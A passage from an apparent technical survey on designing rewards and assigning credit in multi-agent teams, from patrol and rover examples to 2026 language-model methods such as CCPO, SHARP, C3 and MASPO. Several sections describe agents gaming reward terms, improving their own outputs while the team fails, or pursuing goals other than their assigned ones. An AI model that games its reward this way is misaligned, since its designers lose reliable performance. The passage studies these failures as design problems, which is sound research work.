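The second step holds because the best value of Ŵ is at least Ŵ(o). For g = 0.632 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.632 × 0.9/1.1, or about 0.517. For δ = 0.25 it is 0.379.

Errors that scale every value by the same factor don't affect the guarantee, so the general correction is to multiply the guarantee g by the lowest ratio of assumed to true value, Ŵ/W, and divide it by the highest. Suppose the designer assumes that vehicles destroy their targets with probability 0.8, but the true figure is 0.6. The assumed value of sending one vehicle is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times the true value, but the ratio approaches 1 as more vehicles attack the same target. The optimised rule's guarantee for ten vehicles therefore falls from 0.688 to about 0.688/1.33 = 0.516.

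The bound requires Ŵ to be accurate everywhere, and a small average error is not enough. Suppose each of ten patrols has a private site correctly valued at 1, and all can reach a shared site that is worth nothing but that a faulty sensor reports as worth 20. Under equal sharing, each patrol expects at least 2 at the shared site, so all ten go there and the true W is 0. Adding more correctly valued sites would not help, because the agents look for high values and would still choose the overvalued site.

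No bound in terms of the average error is therefore possible. The utility can still limit the damage from such an error. Marginal contribution would send only one patrol to the worthless site, leaving W at 9, because Ŵ gives no value to a second patrol there. If Ŵ credited every additional patrol with another 20, marginal contribution would send all ten there too.

The calculation also assumes that all agents use the same fixed Ŵ. Balcan and colleagues examined agents whose costs fluctuate slightly from one move to the next. In some cost-sharing games, fluctuations of a constant percentage can move agents that choose their best responses from a nearly optimal equilibrium to one whose cost is about n times the optimum. If agents accept any improvement instead of choosing the best one, even exponentially small fluctuations can cause an exponentially large increase in cost. A designer can reduce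 this risk by giving all agents the same measurements and updating those measurements only at set intervals.

### Tests before deployment

Each test should use the largest team the system might contain and the adjustment rule that the agents will really use.

| Test | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|
| Remove each communication link in turn, then several at once. | Two agents stay at one site while a valuable site that one of them could reach is empty. |
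| Look for cycles in the information graph among agents that share sites, and run the adjustment rule on them. | Agents keep changing sites although nothing in the environment has changed. |
| Cut all communication. | Most agents crowd the few most valuable sites. |
| Freeze one agent at each of its sites in turn. | The other agents do not fill the gap, and W falls by much more than that agent's contribution. |
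| Let one agent move at random, then let it try to lower W. | The others drift to a worse arrangement and stay there after the faulty agent has gone. |
| Broadcast the position of an agent that does not exist. | A valuable site stays empty although the agents' records list it as occupied. |
| Vary the measured values by a few percent between moves. | W declines over time, although each agent's move looks like an improvement to that agent. |
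| Let the agents settle, then measure the true value of the sites they chose by independent means. | The W in the program is high or rising while the independent measure is low or falling. |

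## Applying the method to agents that learn over time

To compute a one-shot difference utility, a designer replaces one agent's action with a default and calculates W again. This is harder in a long task, because the other agents may see the result of an early action and behave differently from then on. The designer may then have to simulate or estimate everything that would have followed the default.

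### Difference rewards for a sequence of actions

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, extended the wonderful life utility to whole sequences of actions. Their agents are rovers that collect tokens on a grid. Each token counts once per episode, so W is the total value of the squares that at least one rover visits. Let z be the record of every rover's path, and z₋ᵢ the same record without rover i. The time-extended difference utility is

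Dᵢ(z) = W(z) − W(z₋ᵢ),

which is the value of the tokens that only rover i reached.

A rover that received this number once, at the end of an episode, could hardly tell which of its moves had helped. Tumer and Agogino therefore split it into a reward for each step:

rᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(first t steps) − Dᵢ(first t − 1 steps).

The rewards add up to Dᵢ(z), but some can be negative. Suppose an episode lasts two steps. Rover 2 has a token worth 10 one step to its left and a token worth 5 two steps to its right. Rover 1 can reach the first token in two steps. If rover 2 goes left, it receives 10 for the first step. Rover 1 then arrives at the same square, and rover 2 receives −10, because the team would have had that token by then without rover 2. Its total is 0. Going right earns it 5, so it goes right, and W is 15 instead of 10. A rover rewarded for the value of the tokens it picked up would have gone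 left.

In the main experiment, 40 rovers had 20 steps on a 20 by 20 grid with the best tokens in one corner. Rovers rewarded for their own tokens all headed for that corner and did worse than rovers that moved at random. Rovers rewarded with W learned slowly. Difference rewards worked much better, and the version with the average action as its default came close to the optimum. With 100 rovers on a larger grid, the rovers rewarded with W fell further behind.

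The calculation holds the other rovers' paths fixed. This causes little error on the grid, where each rover chooses its moves from its own position and would have taken much the same path without the deleted rover. But the calculation fails when agents respond to one another. Suppose a scout reports the location of a token worth 10, and a collector fetches it. Deleting the scout while keeping the collector's path leaves W unchanged, so the scout's difference reward is 0. To give the scout credit for the report, the designer has to know where the collector would have gone without it.

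### When a re-run gives the right answer

One way to measure the report's effect is to change it and rerun the episode from that point. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models up to July 2026, gives two conditions for this to work. Both runs must start from the same complete state, including anything hidden, and must follow the same rules afterwards. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect.

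Logs cannot replace a re-run if they leave out something important. Zhang proves that it may be impossible to tell from them even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses tool 1 on busy days and tool 0 on quiet days, the task always succeeds, and the log does not record which days were busy. The log would be the same whether tool 1 always works and tool 0 would have failed on busy days, or tool 0 always works and tool 1 would have failed on quiet days. Tool 1 is the better tool in the first case and the worse one in the second.

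Re-running a physical system is usually impractical, so the first deep-learning methods relied on estimates. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, trains a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's future reward from the state and the joint action. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction over all its possible actions. This is the aristocrat utility with a learned prediction in place of W. The credit is misleading when the critic's predictions are wrong for actions that agents seldom try, and computing it requires a short list of possible actions, so the method can't handle free text. VDN (2017) and QMIX (2018) instead calculate the team's predicted value from one value per agent. VDN adds these values, while QMIX allows any formula in which a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's. Both give misleading predictions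 when an action's value depends on what others do at the same moment. In the earlier example, two robots can move a crate worth 10 together or do small jobs worth 0.1 each. If they try both options equally often, the best-fitting sum predicts 2.6 when one robot pushes the crate alone and the other does its small job, although the true value is 0.1. QMIX has a similar problem with two patrols that must choose different sites, because the better site for each depends on the other's choice.

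### Removing an agent from a language-model team

Teams of language models often receive a single reward for a correct final answer, and the simplest training method gives that reward to every agent. Many of these teams learn through GRPO, an algorithm that generates several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Several methods from 2026 keep this kind of training but calculate a separate reward for each agent.

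*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced CCPO, which trains a pair of models. The Thinker writes out its reasoning, and the Solver reads it and answers. The Solver also answers the problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's solo score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker receives 1 when its reasoning corrects an answer the Solver would have got wrong alone, 0 when it makes no difference, and −1 when it misleads a Solver that would have been right. The Solver's credit can't be calculated this way because removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its reward combines the team and solo scores.

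The solo run does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it works like the subtracted term in a difference utility, and the Thinker's reward stays aligned with the team's score. Whether it also reduces noise depends on how good a baseline the solo score is. Li and colleagues trained four base models on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared CCPO with a shared reward.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
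|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so even the drop of 12.5 points is only five answers. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers. With another training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 under CCPO, below the 87.0% it scored under the shared reward.

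The same paper also tests SEPO, a method that uses no solo runs. The agents rate their own and each other's contributions, and the ratings shift each agent's reward by a limited amount. An agent that overrates itself gets more credit for a right answer and more blame for a wrong one. The results were as mixed as CCPO's.

### SHARP: three rewards in one

In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), researchers at the ride-hailing company Didi and several universities introduced SHARP, a method for larger teams. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers use tools to complete them. One model plays every role, with different instructions for each. The reward of agent m is

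Rₘ = α · (team success) + β · (marginal credit) + γ · (valid tool calls).

Team success is 1 for every agent if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. A worker's marginal credit is the team's score minus the score after masking only that worker's part of the transcript. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The last term is the average validity of the agent's own tool calls.

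The SHARP paper calls its credit for each worker Shapley credit, but SHARP only removes one worker at a time from the full team, so it uses marginal contribution. If two workers both find the one fact that the answer needs, the team still succeeds when either one is removed, and each gets a marginal credit of 0. The Shapley value would give each of them a credit of 1/2. In SHARP, only the team-success term rewards them for finding the fact.

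Qwen3-8B trained with SHARP scored an average of 32.56 on four sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning or searching. The best competing team, MATPO, which learns from the team's reward alone, scored 30.81, and the best single agent scored 27.89. SHARP's relative gains over these two were about 6% and 17%, well below the paper's headline averages of 14.05% over other teams and 23.66% over single agents. On MuSiQue, one of the four sets, the score was 47.00 without marginal credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both.

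Even after this training, only 12.96% of the workers had positive credit, and 4.40% had negative credit. The other 83% made no difference by this measure, though some may have been redundant, like the two workers who found the same fact.

### C3: replacing one message

CCPO and SHARP measure what an agent's presence adds. C3, from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measures how good one message is compared with others that the same agent might have written:

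1. Record a run of the team, with the models held fixed.
2. Go back to one agent's turn and sample several alternative messages.
3. Insert each message into the record and let the later agents finish the task, several times if the budget allows.
4. Credit each message with its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

Suppose an agent proposes two plans and the next agent tries each four times. If the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so their credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

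The re-runs are exact, apart from sampling noise, if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. If an agent has changed an outside database, restoring the text does not restore the database, so the re-run may not be exact.

Removing an agent measures something different from replacing its message with a typical one. Suppose the Solver succeeds 50% of the time alone, 80% with typical notes from the Thinker, and 70% with one particular set of notes. Removal gives those notes a credit of +20 points, although they are worse than the Thinker's usual work. Comparing them with typical notes gives −10 points. Chen and colleagues show that removal shifts the credit of every message at that turn by the same amount, and that more runs do not reduce the shift. The messages are still ranked correctly,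 and GRPO's comparison of attempts at the same problem should cancel much of the shift, but credits for different agents are not comparable.

C3 also allows a direct test of learned critics. With the models held fixed, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using 16 fresh continuations of each. Rankings from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. Rankings from a critic trained on the same data as C3 had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference.

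They then trained a two-agent team of Qwen3-4B models with five random seeds per method. On MATH500, C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which uses a shared score, and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a critic. On two easier tests, all three methods scored within about one point of each other. The models could write only 512 tokens in this experiment. In a second experiment, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, a partly different set of tests and one training run per method, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.26 points and MAPPO by 1.17. C3's large advantage on MATH500 may therefore depend partly on the 512-token limit. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the second experiment, because each re-run reuses the beginning of the record.

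C3's credit becomes less reliable in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split each message's continuations into two halves and compared the rankings of the first agent's messages from each half. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The noise only about doubled between two agents and ten, but the differences between the first agent's messages almost disappeared. By the paper's formula, a ten-agent chain would need roughly 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two, to match the two-agent chain. The credit is still unbiased in a long chain, but with the number of continuations tested, the first agent could learn almost nothing from it.

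### Agents that succeed while the team fails

Designers can also improve a team by rewriting the agents' instructions and leaving the models unchanged. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, automated this in May 2026. One model proposes new prompts for an agent, and an evaluator model compares the results with those of the old prompt, without needing the correct answers. A new prompt's score is the average over test cases of

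0.4 · (its own output improves) + 0.4 · (share of the next agents whose outputs improve) + 0.2 · (the final answer improves).

Local-global misalignment occurs when an agent's own output improves but the final answer or the output of at least one of the next agents does not. For example, a reviewer told to be thorough might produce a better list of objections that leads the next agent to abandon a correct solution. MASPO stores these violations of the alignment condition and includes up to three of them when it requests new prompts.

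MASPO changes the agents' prompts one agent at a time, a few steps per turn, over three rounds. Old scores may be out of date by an agent's next turn, because the agents before it now write something different. MASPO therefore retests the surviving prompts at the start of each turn.

With Qwen3-8B agents, MASPO raised a sequential team's average accuracy across six benchmarks from 65.31% to 70.39%. The best method that tuned each prompt separately reached 66.56%. For a hierarchical team, MASPO raised the average from 68.32% to 71.05%, and the best separate-tuning method reached 69.01%.

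The joint score can itself be misaligned. A prompt that always improves the agent's own output and the next agents' outputs, but never the final answer, scores 0.8, while one that improves only the final answer scores 0.2. A designer who has some correct answers should use them to check the whole team's accuracy separately.

### Credit for messages, helpers and stopping

Zhang's earlier survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), collected 84 works up to 4 May 2026. Only two of them attach a reward to individual messages, and only C3 estimates what a different message would have led to. Zhang alone chose and classified the works, so the counts describe that collection and may miss other work.

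Credit is also scarce for the orchestrator. The survey identifies three systems that clearly reward its decisions. One is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which can run up to 100 sub-agents. Its orchestrator's reward is

task success + λ₁ · (speedup from parallel work) + λ₂ · (sub-agents that finish).

The second term encourages the orchestrator to use helpers, but a naive version would also reward it for starting helpers that do nothing useful. The third term discourages this. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on task success. Moonshot has not published the schedule for this reduction.

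Zhang found no method that gives credit for deciding not to start another agent, and none that explicitly trains the decision to stop. C3 suggests a way to do both. If the record contains these decisions, a designer can replace "start a helper" with "carry on alone" and run the rest again. But Chen and colleagues trained only a two-agent team, and re-runs would take a lot of computation in a system that runs for thousands of steps. Combining several kinds of credit could also count the same success twice, if a useful message earns one reward for its author and another for the orchestrator that requested it.

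### Do language models play the assigned game?

All the equilibrium guarantees assume that agents maximise their assigned utilities. A simple program can be built to do this, but a language model that has read a description of its utility may not.

In April 2026, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang) tested this with agents based on Google's Gemini Pro. In the resource allocation game, each agent bids for part of a shared resource, receives a share in proportion to its bid, and pays what it bid. In the Cournot game, each agent chooses a quantity, and every unit becomes less profitable as the total rises. The payoffs per round with two identical agents in each game are as follows.

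| Game | Nash equilibrium | Cooperation | Payoff from breaking away alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation | Both bid 0.5 and earn 0.50 | Both bid 0.1 and earn 0.90 | 1.21 |
| Cournot | Both choose 5 and earn 25 | Both choose 3.75 and earn 28.1 | 31.6 |

The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only their current-round utility played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their own total over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their starting point. A third prompt, for the resource game, also asked for the highest total, but added that everyone would gain if all agents lowered their bids. It advised each agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish high ones. With this prompt, the agents came close to the best joint outcome.

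In one Cournot game, both agents began with a quantity of 5. The first cut its quantity to 4 and then to 3.75, the second followed, and both were at 3.75 by round 5. When the researchers forced the opponent up to 5.625, the agent retaliated by returning to 5. When they then forced the opponent down to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. It raised its quantity again as the last round approached and ended with its best response. Larger groups also cooperated if the agents could see one another's actions. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, although the total is all an agent needs to work out its own payoff.

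Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. But the third prompt recommends cooperation, so the experiment is better evidence of how wording influences the agents than of what they would do unprompted. It also shows that they can play the assigned game when the instructions are narrow enough. The paper cites earlier studies with conflicting results, in which some agents kept prices above the competitive level and others acted almost at random.

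Cooperation raised the agents' payoffs in the Cournot game, but the guarantees from earlier sections do not cover it. Each cooperating agent could raise its payoff from 28.1 to 31.6 by switching alone, so the agents are not at an equilibrium of the one-round game. Their regret is about 3.5 per round, so the smoothness bound for low-regret agents gives no useful guarantee either. Yao and colleagues describe each agent as maximising its own payoff plus a weight times the others' payoffs, minus a weighted penalty for unequal actions. With two adjustable weights and one observed action per round, this model can fit almost any behaviour. The weights also changed during a single game, so a designer cannot use these utilities to calculate a guarantee in advance.

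Cooperation among agents does not always help the designer either. In the Yao experiment, the measure of success was the agents' total payoff, but assigned utilities need not add up to W. Suppose ten vehicles can each attack a shared target worth 1 or a private target worth 0.001, and each attack succeeds with probability 0.5. Under marginal contribution, a vehicle always receives at least 0.00098 at the shared target and only 0.0005 at its private one. Ten self-interested vehicles would therefore all attack the shared target, which is optimal and gives a W of 0.999, but their utilities would total only 0.01. Vehicles that cooperated to maximise this total would send one vehicle to the shared target and nine to private ones, making both the total and W 0.50. That is about half the optimum, whereas any equilibrium under marginal contribution achieves at least two thirds of it in this kind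 of problem.

Designers can check for such behaviour by measuring the deviation gain, which *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines as the most an agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. It is zero for every agent at an equilibrium. If it stays well above zero after learning has settled, the agents are maximising something other than their assigned utilities or have failed to find better actions. Training a model on an assigned reward might make it follow that reward more closely than a prompt does. The SHARP, CCPO and C3 experiments do not show whether this is so, because they measured team performance and not whether any agent could still gain by acting differently.

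### Objectives in plain language

In *The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026), Su, Sun and Yu argue that hand-written numerical rewards are becoming obsolete. They expect that people will describe what they want in ordinary language, and that language models will turn the description into rewards and revise them when agents misbehave. Their strongest evidence is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks.

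This evidence comes mainly from single agents, and Su and colleagues propose experiments to test the idea on teams. They acknowledge that attributing results to individual agents would still be difficult. A shared description of the objective does not determine how to divide credit among the agents. "Cover as much value as possible" fully describes the objective of the ten patrols, but equal sharing, Gairing's rule and marginal contribution are all reasonable ways to turn it into individual rewards. A language model could choose among them, or solve the linear program for the best worst-case rule, but that would still be reward design. Its choice would determine whether W at equilibrium is 1.1, 1.4 or 2.0 for the patrols.
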